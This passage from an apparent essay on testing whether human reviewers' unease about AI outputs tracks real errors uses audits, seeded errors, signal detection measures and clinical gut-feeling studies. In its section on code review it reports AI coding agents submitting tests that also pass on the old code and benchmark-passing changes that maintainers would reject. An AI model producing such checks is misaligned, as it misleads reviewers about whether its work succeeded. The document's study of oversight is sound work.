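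If a colleague checks a random tenth of the pharmacist's 1,655 accepted drafts, or about 166, he should find about 4 errors, which implies about 40 among all the accepted drafts. Adding the 60 errors she flagged gives a total of about 100, so her hit rate is about 60 per cent. Without an audit, she had heard of only 4 misses from all 1,655 drafts, about as many as the colleague should find in a tenth of them.

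The number will vary by chance. An audit of this size would find between two and six errors about four times in five, which would put her hit rate between 75 and 50 per cent. The range is wide, but all of it is well below 94 per cent, and she can narrow it by repeating the audit and pooling the results.

The sample has to be random, because an auditor who picks the drafts that look doubtful can't multiply his count by ten to estimate the total. He also needs the patient's record and the current guidelines, since he is likely to miss the same plausible errors as the reviewer if he reads only the draft. If he catches only half the errors in his sample, he will find about two and put the reviewer's hit rate at 75 per cent.

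Testing one's own judgement can require a sacrifice. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can predict which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, which may be the only reason they tip well. To test himself, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and he might lose income. Einhorn and Hogarth weren't sure that people would accept such a loss in order to learn, even if they understood the problem. The pharmacist can test her judgement more easily, because her audit takes a colleague's time but doesn't require anyone to treat a patient worse. If the colleague checks the drafts before they go out, he can also correct the errors he finds.

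Checking work after it has been accepted can reveal many problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI coding agents had made to speed up software. Of 30 changes that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse, though the sample is too small to give a precise rate. The people who accepted those nine may have had no reason to suspect a mistake, since software that is no faster still runs.

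### How quickly different reviewers find out

Review jobs differ greatly in how soon an error comes to light, and in what may never come to light at all:

| Output under review | How errors come to light | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | A test fails, often within minutes | Faults that no test covers |
| Proofs put through a proof checker | The checker rejects the proof | A formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
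| Legal citations | Someone looks up the case | A real case that doesn't support the argument |
| Medical messages | A patient gets worse or complains, perhaps weeks later | Harm that nobody connects with the message |
| Research proposals | Someone does the research, which takes months | How the rejected proposals would have turned out |

Software developers are well placed to learn when they were wrong because they can run automated tests on a change before accepting it. But tests cover only what someone thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much tests miss. METR, which evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software and tests grade the fixes. It asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had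 passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. They objected to the style of some changes, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. The figure may be lower for current models that can respond to comments, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had only one attempt.

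The maintainers' verdicts were imperfect feedback too. METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68 per cent. The estimate of one half already allows for this inconsistency, but a developer trying to learn from such verdicts would also have to allow for it, because a rejection may reflect one maintainer's taste.

A failed test doesn't always mean the code is wrong. OpenAI notes in a discussion of coding benchmarks that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests can be so strict that they reject other correct solutions. In a small check, METR found overly strict tests for only one of 27 problems.

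Tests are even less informative when the AI system that wrote the code also wrote them. In 17 of 28 accepted changes in *Merged, Not Measured*, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had improved anything. A reviewer can check for this by running the new tests on the old code, where they should fail.

Many reviewers are already more suspicious of code that passes automated checks when AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed such checks without asking for further explanation. Willingness dropped most for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones and 21 were more willing. More experienced reviewers did not differ reliably from the rest. The survey can't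 show whether this suspicion helps reviewers catch errors, because it asked about willingness, not real decisions.

### What a proof checker leaves to judgement

Proof checkers give even clearer feedback than tests. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain that this guarantee covers the *formal statement*, the theorem as written in Lean. The kernel can't check whether that statement matches the theorem the mathematician meant.

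A problem and its Lean version can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. The problem may concern all positive integers, while the Lean version uses the natural numbers, which include zero. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0, and so does dividing by zero. A translator may also leave out a necessary assumption or half of the question. In the worst case, the assumptions contradict one another. Any statement can then be proved from them, so a correct proof establishes nothing about the original problem.

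Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks. They got 4,833 warnings, including 398 with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Many of the versions share problems, so these counts don't give an error rate. They also describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear to succeed without a proper check by the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

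Some AI systems for formal mathematics now separately check that the formal statement matches the original theorem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) does this before the long work of proving, which would be wasted on the wrong theorem. A reviewing agent compares the original theorem with its Lean version and looks for differences in the assumptions, definitions and conclusion. *AIProver* (2026) has the model go through the English theorem clause by clause and find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each one. The model then works in the other direction, which the instructions call "the half that gets skipped", and looks for anything in the Lean statement that isn't required by the English.

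A human reviewer can use the same procedure, and it leaves her much less to judge, since a statement of a few lines may have a proof of many pages. But she gets poor feedback on whether she judged the statement correctly. Lean accepts a correct proof even when it proves the wrong statement, so she may discover the mistake only when someone tries to use the theorem and finds it isn't the one they needed.

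### Medical messages and legal citations

Doctors who send AI-drafted messages have no equivalent of a test or a proof checker. They notice at once that the drafts save effort. In Biro's simulated inbox, 80 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Doctors take longer to find out about errors. A doctor who sends the parent of a seriously ill child advice about stomach viruses may not hear about the mistake if the parent takes the child to another hospital.

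Emergency clinicians describe the same difficulty with their own decisions. *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* reports interviews with clinicians who decide whether to give injured patients blood before they reach hospital. "Are we actually getting it right or not?" one asked. "I'd love to know." None mentioned a standard method for evaluating their decisions. One described a pendulum effect, in which a few cases where blood seemed to come too early or too late could affect the next decision. If a reviewer hears about only a few of her errors, they could affect her next judgment in the same way.

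Sometimes the decision changes the outcome. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of earlier research, cites work on predictions after cardiac arrest, where clinicians rarely get unbiased feedback and their predictions may be self-fulfilling. If a team expects a patient to die and limits treatment, the patient's death will seem to prove them right. The environment of Hogarth's typhoid doctor was wicked for the same reason. Most reviewers of AI messages don't affect outcomes so directly, though if a patient follows bad advice and gets worse, the illness may seem to be the cause.

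Reviewers of legal citations can quickly learn whether they were wrong, but only if somebody checks. A lawyer can usually find out in minutes whether a court case exists. Deciding whether it supports the argument means reading it, and two competent lawyers may disagree. In a lawsuit, the other side has a motive to check citations, but perhaps nobody will ever check those in a private letter of advice. A lawyer who reviews such letters would therefore do well to look up a random sample of the citations that seemed fine to her.

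### Research ideas before and after execution

Feedback on research proposals is among the slowest and most expensive to get, because somebody has to do the research. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for research on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had proposed them. They rated the AI ideas higher for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid to have the ideas carried out to see whether those ratings would hold up.

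They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, some of whom had rated ideas in the earlier study, reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Each project received four or five reviews.

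The AI ideas lost much more than the human ones on every measure that both rounds used:

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the difference was statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas also ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

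Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the result. Reviewers gave both groups similar marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Six AI ideas had called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more.

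The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. In the second round, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. For most measures, an idea's first score was only weakly related to its second. AI ideas that were first rated more exciting even tended to be rated less exciting after execution.

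Si and colleagues did not test whether reviewers improve once they hear how the ideas they rated turned out. The study's evidence on learning is also limited because all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old.

Si and colleagues avoided selective feedback by assigning ideas at random rather than by score. A funding body normally sees results only from the proposals it supports. If it had chosen by the first round of scores, it would have favoured the AI ideas. It might then have blamed their disappointing results on the difficulty of research, without seeing how the rejected human ideas would have done. But the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, which few organisations would spend on checking their reviewers.

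Two 2026 papers build on the study without carrying out new ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares the overall range of AI ideas with the ideas in published papers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* revisits Si and colleagues' results and lists one of their proposals as still open: using the results of experiments to improve later ideas. Si and colleagues also suggested training models to predict which ideas will work. This would be faster than doing the research, but someone would still have to carry out some of the ideas to check the predictions.

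## Testing whether unease tracks real errors

Auditing accepted drafts is a slow way to test a reviewer, because a colleague has to check about 166 of the pharmacist's drafts to find four errors. He can learn more from fewer drafts by planting errors himself. He can also then measure her unease separately from her decision to flag or accept a draft.

The test runs alongside her normal work:

1. The pharmacist reads each draft once, at her usual pace, and scores her unease before she looks anything up. A score of 0 means the draft feels right, 1 means she has no feeling either way, and 2, 3 and 4 mean slight, clear and strong unease. She also notes whether she can already name an error.
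2. A colleague mixes two kinds of test draft into her queue: drafts with *seeded errors*, which he has planted, and drafts he knows to be sound. She knows that a test is under way but not which drafts belong to it. He withdraws the seeded drafts before any doctor can act on them.
3. Someone who has not seen her scores establishes the right answer for every test draft, using the patient's record and the current guidelines.
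4. The colleague keeps the results separately for each reviewer and each type of error.

The reviewer has to score the draft before checking it, or the score will partly reflect what she found. Her note on whether she can name an error separates unease from ordinary detection. If she sees at once that two starting doses conflict, she has found an error and doesn't need to rely on a feeling. Scores from a first reading would have shown whether the physicians who sent flawed replies in Biro's study had felt uneasy about them.

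The person who establishes the answers must not see her scores, because he might search harder in the drafts that worried her. He can also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that problem descriptions, accepted code and tests from open-source projects don't always match, because developers wrote them to collaborate with one another, not to grade AI models. In the pharmacist's test, if a draft marked "sound" contained an undiscovered error, her justified worry about it would be counted as a false alarm.

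### Realistic errors and sound drafts

Seeded errors have to resemble the ones the AI system makes. If the colleague changes a dose from 5 mg to 500 mg, the pharmacist will notice, and her result will overstate how well she catches real errors. A subtler error can also inflate her result if the edit disturbs the surrounding prose, as it did in about a third of the *Beyond Imitation* passages that human raters read. She might react to the clumsy edit instead of the error. The colleague can check for this by rewording a sentence in some of the sound drafts without changing its meaning. If those drafts worry her more often than untouched sound drafts, she is reacting to his editing.

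The best errors to plant are ones that the system has made and that random audits or complaints have revealed. The mix of errors also matters. Most of the errors made by both AI scribes that Biro's group tested were omissions, so a test full of wrong doses would be a poor measure of how well someone reviews their notes. But the colleague can only plant kinds of error that somebody has already found. The test will leave out any other kinds, and reviewers may be worst at sensing those.

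The test needs sound drafts as well as flawed ones, because a reviewer who felt uneasy about everything would score 100 per cent on flawed drafts alone. A reviewer's reactions to sound drafts show how often she worries without cause and how many of her successes could be luck. If she is uneasy about 15 per cent of sound drafts because of their style or because she is tired, she will be uneasy about roughly 15 per cent of flawed drafts for the same reasons, even if the errors have no effect on her.

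### Separating skill from readiness to complain

The pharmacist's hit rate in the running example is 60 per cent. Her *false-alarm rate*, the proportion of sound drafts that make her uneasy, is 285 out of 1,900, or 15 per cent.

Dividing 60 by 15 gives the *likelihood ratio* of her unease, which is 4. She feels uneasy four times as often about a flawed draft as about a sound one. She stays calm with 40 per cent of flawed drafts and 85 per cent of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio of her calm is about 0.47. A ratio of 1 would mean that the feeling carries no information.

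These figures depend partly on how readily the pharmacist reports unease. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates that readiness from her ability to tell flawed drafts from sound ones. Suppose every draft causes some unease. Flawed drafts cause more on average, but the amounts vary so much that the two groups overlap. She reports unease whenever the amount passes her personal threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she will catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but she won't be better at telling the drafts apart.

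The measure *d-prime*, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, counted in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of spread). The formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. For the pharmacist, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.15) is −1.04, so d′ is about 1.3. Someone who can't tell flawed drafts from sound ones has a d′ of 0. At 1.3, a randomly chosen flawed draft would bother her more than a randomly chosen sound one about 82 per cent of the time.

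| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of unease | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| The pharmacist with a lower threshold | 78% | 30% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| The pharmacist with a higher threshold | 36% | 5% | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| A colleague who objects to most drafts | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Someone who flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |

The colleague who objects to most drafts catches more errors than anyone else in the table, so he would look like the best reviewer in a test that included only flawed drafts. But his d′ is less than half the pharmacist's.

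The calculation assumes that unease follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups of drafts, which may not be true. As a rough check, the colleague can use the 0 to 4 scale to count only scores of 4 as unease, then scores of 3 or more, then 2 or more, and work out d′ each time. If the answers differ a lot, he should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each cut-off instead of a single d′.

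### How the error share changes the meaning of a feeling

The chance that a particular worrying draft is wrong depends partly on the *error share*, the proportion of drafts under review that are flawed, so it cannot be calculated from the likelihood ratio or d′ alone. With the running example's error share of 5 per cent, a draft that makes the pharmacist uneasy has a 17.4 per cent chance of being wrong (60 of 345 drafts), and a draft that doesn't has a 2.4 per cent chance (40 of 1,655).

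Now suppose the system is worse and 400 of the 2,000 drafts are flawed. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, she is uneasy about 240 flawed drafts and 240 sound ones, so half the drafts she is uneasy about are flawed.

| Error share | Chance of error after unease | Chance of error after calm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 10.5% |

A shorter way to get these figures is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. When 5 per cent of drafts are flawed, the odds that a given draft is flawed are 1 to 19. If the reviewer feels uneasy about it, the likelihood ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or 17.4 per cent.

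The pharmacist's calm is therefore less reassuring when the system makes more errors. If 20 per cent of drafts are wrong, a draft she feels calm about is more than four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if 5 per cent were, even though her skill is the same.

The colleague can't read these chances off the test, because he chose its error share himself. If half the test drafts were flawed, her unease would be right 80 per cent of the time, a badly misleading figure for her usual queue. He should take only the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the test and combine them with the error share in ordinary work. Even those rates may change if she knows that a batch is full of errors and so worries more easily. Spreading the test drafts thinly through her usual queue helps avoid this. Adding 40 seeded drafts and 100 known sound ones to a queue of 2,000 raises the error share only from 5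 to about 6.5 per cent.

### How many test drafts are enough

Suppose the pharmacist is uneasy about 24 of the 40 seeded drafts. Her measured hit rate is 60 per cent, but a different set of 40 errors might have given a different figure. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 0.077. The usual 95 per cent range extends about twice that far in each direction, from about 45 to 75 per cent.

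If she is also uneasy about 15 of the 100 sound drafts, her false-alarm rate is 15 per cent, give or take 7 points. Given the uncertainty in both rates, her likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 6.8. If 5 per cent of drafts contain errors, the chance that a draft she is uneasy about contains one could then be anywhere from 11 to 26 per cent. This range is narrow enough to show that her unease has some value, but too wide to rank her against a colleague with a likelihood ratio of 3. Halving the margin on her hit rate would take four times as many errors, or 160.

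Results for a single type of error are much less precise. The 40 seeds might include eight of each type:

| Seeded error | Uneasy about | Plausible range for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | 7 of 8 | 53–98% |
| Conflict with a record | 6 of 8 | 41–93% |
| Odd citation | 5 of 8 | 31–86% |
| Missing item | 4 of 8 | 22–79% |
| Plausible false detail | 2 of 8 | 7–59% |

The contradictions plainly bothered her, but the plausible false details may not have. With a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, she would be uneasy about two or more of any eight drafts about a third of the time, even if they contained no errors. On this evidence, although her overall hit rate is 60 per cent, her lack of unease is almost no reason to think a draft is free of plausible false details. The colleague could get better figures for each type of error by repeating the test or by pooling several reviewers,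 though pooling would hide the differences between them.

### What medicine has learned by measuring gut feelings

Medical researchers have run studies much like this test, except that real illnesses take the place of seeded errors. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed records of 3,890 children with an acute illness who saw family doctors or community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor recorded a clinical impression based on the history and examination. The doctor also recorded, as a separate judgement, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. A panel that did not know these judgements later decided which children had been admitted to hospital with a serious infection.

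There were 21 such children. The doctors had had a gut feeling about 13 of them, or 62 per cent, and about 107 of the other 3,869, or 2.8 per cent. The likelihood ratio was 22.4, and d′ works out at about 2.2, much better than the pharmacist's. But serious infection was so rare that only 10.8 per cent of the gut feelings were correct.

Van den Bruel's group also looked at the 3,369 children whose illness had seemed minor on clinical assessment. Six of them had a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong in two of those six children and in about 44 of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. These cases most closely resemble a reviewer's unexplained unease, because the examination had given the doctors no reason for concern. However, the ratio depends on only two correct gut feelings, and its plausible range is 7.9 to 82.

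The study also shows why a test should record feelings as well as decisions. Doctors did not refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, but they had a gut feeling about four of those nine. A study that counted only referrals would have missed those four gut feelings.

Doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra hospital tests may have revealed infections that would otherwise have been missed. This would make the feeling look more accurate than it was. A colleague testing the pharmacist can avoid this problem by checking every test draft equally thoroughly, whatever the pharmacist felt about it.

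The results in Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues' *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (2022) are very close to the running example. In four Spanish provinces, 155 family doctors recorded their gut feelings in a questionnaire after seeing 1,487 adults with a new complaint. They felt alarm in 22 per cent of consultations and reassurance in 75 per cent. Within two months, 4.6 per cent of the patients who could be followed up had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The alarm had a hit rate of 59 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent. About 12 per cent of the patients whose doctors felt alarm had a serious disease, compared with 2.5 per cent of those whose doctors felt reassured. These doctors also ordered more tests after feeling alarm, so the same doubt applies.

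Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at a hospital emergency department in Riga. A doctor's gut feeling that a child had a serious infection had a likelihood ratio of 3.1 overall, 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the study was too small to show that experience made the difference. In 21 of the 23 cases where a doctor rightly sensed a serious infection, the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath.

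A large English study was less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) used records of 8,377 children with a cough and respiratory infection. Doctors and nurses answered yes or no to the statement "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'". They said yes for 20 per cent of the children, whereas the Flemish doctors had reported a gut feeling about 3 per cent. Within 30 days, hospitals admitted 30 of the 1,706 children who had caused a gut feeling and 48 of the 6,671 who had not. Those counts give a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

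| Study | Share with serious illness | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of illness after a gut feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | 0.5% | 62% | 3% | 22.4 | 11% |
| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | 4.6% | 59% | 21% | 2.8 | 12% |
| Urbane and colleagues | 28% | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 55% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 0.9% | 38% | 20% | 1.9 | 2% |

Gut feelings were right far more often among doctors in Riga than among doctors in Flanders, even though the likelihood ratio for a gut feeling was much lower in Riga. This is because more than a quarter of the children the Riga doctors saw had a serious infection, compared with one in 185 in Flanders.

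When Turnbull and colleagues allowed for recorded signs such as wheezing, the link between gut feeling and hospital admission almost disappeared. The feeling was still informative on its own, but it added little for a doctor who had already considered the recorded signs. The colleague testing the pharmacist can run a similar test using only drafts that have passed the department's routine checks. If the pharmacist's unease doesn't pick out errors among those drafts, the checks already catch any errors it can detect.

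When a clinician had a gut feeling but rated the illness as mild, Turnbull's group found no clear link with admission, but there were too few admissions to rule out a fairly strong link. The clinicians also prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children who worried them and 26 per cent of the others. Treatment could have prevented some admissions and made correct gut feelings look wrong, although the researchers cite evidence that antibiotics don't reduce admissions for these infections.

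### Measuring nurses' worry and doctors' reassurance

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) tested a graded scale of worry on hospital wards. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, nurses scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and again whenever it changed. On an average day, 0.15 per cent of patients deteriorated enough to need intensive care. The likelihood ratio for such a transfer within 24 hours was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone. Stronger worry therefore signalled greater risk, a difference that a yes-or-no question would have missed. But because transfers were so rare, even a score of 4 raised the daily risk only to 5.8 per cent.

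Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 cases where nurses had suspected deterioration, and at least two of them confirmed it in 77 per cent. They did not examine a comparable sample of patients who had caused no worry, so a patient who got worse unnoticed and then recovered on the ward would never have counted as a miss. The nurses almost always called another clinician when their worry rose to 3 or 4, so their worry may have helped cause some of the transfers it predicted. The score also combined intuition with deliberate assessment, so nobody can say how much of its accuracy came from unexplained feelings.

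Reviews of this research suggest that nurses mean many things by worry. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs underlying it, which they sorted into ten groups. These included changes in breathing and knowing that something was wrong without being able to say why. Worry could arise with or without a change in vital signs. Douw and colleagues could not tell whether letting nurses call an emergency team because of worry alone improved patients' outcomes. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, reviewed 22 articles and concluded that researchers still defined worry poorly, which made its effect hard to measure. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, found similarly varied definitions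 of gut feelings among family doctors. A department that tests its reviewers should therefore give them all the same written definition of each score.

The definition should also distinguish a draft that feels right from one that causes no feeling. Urbane and colleagues asked doctors separately whether they had a gut feeling that a child was seriously ill and whether they felt reassured that the illness would pass by itself. Of the 120 children who gave doctors no gut feeling, 23 (19 per cent) had a serious bacterial infection. Of the 46 children about whom doctors felt reassured, two (4 per cent) did. This is one small study, but it suggests that scores of 0 and 1 on the pharmacist's scale may deserve different amounts of trust, although both count as calm.

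The absence of unease may also be more informative when combined with other evidence. Van den Bruel and Thompson wrote in the *British Journal of General Practice* that the absence of any single clinical feature does not seem to rule out serious infection in a child. They describe a rule that largely rules it out when four features are all absent: a gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged one to two and a half. At least one of these features was present in 97 per cent of the seriously ill children.

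### When experts disagree about the right answer

Everything so far assumes that someone can establish whether an output is flawed. For research proposals, and to some extent for code quality, the only standard to check against may be the opinion of other experts. How often those experts agree with one another then sets a practical limit on how often a reviewer's unease can match their verdicts. If they agree on about 70 per cent of cases, the reviewer's unease is unlikely to match their verdicts much more often than that.

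Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this ceiling for research on AI safety. Ten researchers judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig's group measured how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two researchers in the other pair, who had talked separately.

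Overall, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only the judgements they made with strong confidence after discussion showed clear agreement, at 68 per cent. Baig's group then built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. On those pairs, other researchers' scores supported the same choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

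A reviewer who matched the benchmark's labels 77 per cent of the time would therefore be doing about as well as another expert. But that ceiling applies only to pairs where one proposal seemed clearly better. On ordinary pairs, the researchers agreed so little in their first preferences that those preferences are almost no use for testing whether anyone's unease was justified.

Agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy. Suppose each expert picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 77 per cent would mean each is right about 87 per cent of the time. But the ten researchers all came from two organisations in the same field, and they may share some mistaken beliefs. If so, they could agree 77 per cent of the time even if each were right less than 87 per cent of the time.

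Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time might have prevented some of these disagreements. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A closer reading would not resolve other disagreements. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21 per cent they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and no later experiment could show whose priorities were right.

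Low agreement also occurs outside AI safety. Two experts scored the same 50 proposals for *IdeaScientist* (2026), and their scores correlated at only 0.56.

Code that people have already accepted can serve as a set of known sound outputs, with the same kind of ceiling. METR mixed 47 such changes, all written by humans, in with AI-written ones. They came from three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the maintainers knew only that people had written some of the changes. The maintainers approved 68 per cent of the 47, so if all of them were sound, the false-alarm rate was 32 per cent. Many of these disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85 per cent of the 47 as at least 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable.

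METR corrected for this by dividing each AI model's approval rate by 68 per cent. If the maintainers approved 34 per cent of a model's changes, its corrected score was 50 per cent. The correction keeps the maintainers' inconsistency from lowering the model's score, but it adds uncertainty. The 68 per cent approval rate is based on only 47 changes and has a margin of about 13 points either way, so a corrected score of 50 per cent could be anything from about 42 to 62 per cent. METR's published ranges do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written code from their own projects.

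A reviewer can agree with the experts and still be wrong about quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate the topics and methods that researchers later choose, but warns that a close match doesn't by itself mean better research. Anyone who had checked doubts about the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study against the first round of ratings would have counted many justified doubts as false alarms.

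## What to do when an output feels wrong, and when it does not

When 5 per cent of drafts are flawed, a draft that makes the pharmacist uneasy has only a 17.4 per cent chance of being wrong. If she rejected every draft that bothered her, she would throw away almost five sound drafts for each flawed one. Her unease is therefore a reason to check a draft, but not enough to reject it. Whether the check is worth doing depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

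### The checking threshold

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, and a missed error costs 100 minutes more than correcting it straight away would have. Suppose also that a check always finds the error if there is one. If the chance of an error is p, checking saves 100 × p minutes on average and costs 10. It pays when:

p > cost of a check ÷ cost of a missed error

Here the threshold is 10/100, or 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, the pharmacist should check those that make her uneasy, which have a 17.4 per cent chance of being wrong, and send the others, which have a 2.4 per cent chance. If 20 per cent are wrong, even a draft she feels calm about has a 10.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so she should check everything and use her unease only to decide where to start.

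Doctors use a similar rule, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces to work published in 1980. A doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below one threshold, treats without further tests if it is above a second, higher threshold, and investigates if it is in between. The reviewer's equivalent of treating without tests is to discard the draft and write the answer herself. If that takes 30 minutes, it is better than checking first only when the chance of an error is above about 67 per cent, and none of the pharmacist's feelings corresponds to a chance that high. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for checking AI reasoning, where the best policy is to accept some answers and reject others on a quick, unreliable check, and to use a thorough check only for those in between.

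The hard part is deciding how much weight to give a missed error, because it can harm patients as well as take up staff time. If the pharmacist's department treated a missed error as equivalent to 1,000 minutes, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent and she would have to check every draft even at the lower error share. But full checks can use up the time the AI system was meant to save. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worthwhile even with full review if checking takes much less work than producing the output, as when the tool extracts fields from documents. It isn't worthwhile if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

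Real checks also miss errors. If a check finds only 80 per cent of them, the threshold rises to 10/(0.8 × 100), or 12.5 per cent. The drafts that leave the pharmacist calm at a 20 per cent error share now fall below it, so the case for checking them was never strong with these figures. At the 5 per cent share, the drafts that worry her are worth checking if the check finds at least 58 per cent of errors. The formula leaves out the risk that she changes a dose that was right.

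### How people use intuition to overrule an AI system

People often act on a feeling without checking it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they decided whether to accept an AI system's predictions. Half used a short profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others used an online biography to guess someone's profession. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. The AI was right in 10 cases. Chen and colleagues used "intuition" for any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision, so it covers reasons people could state as well as unexplained unease.

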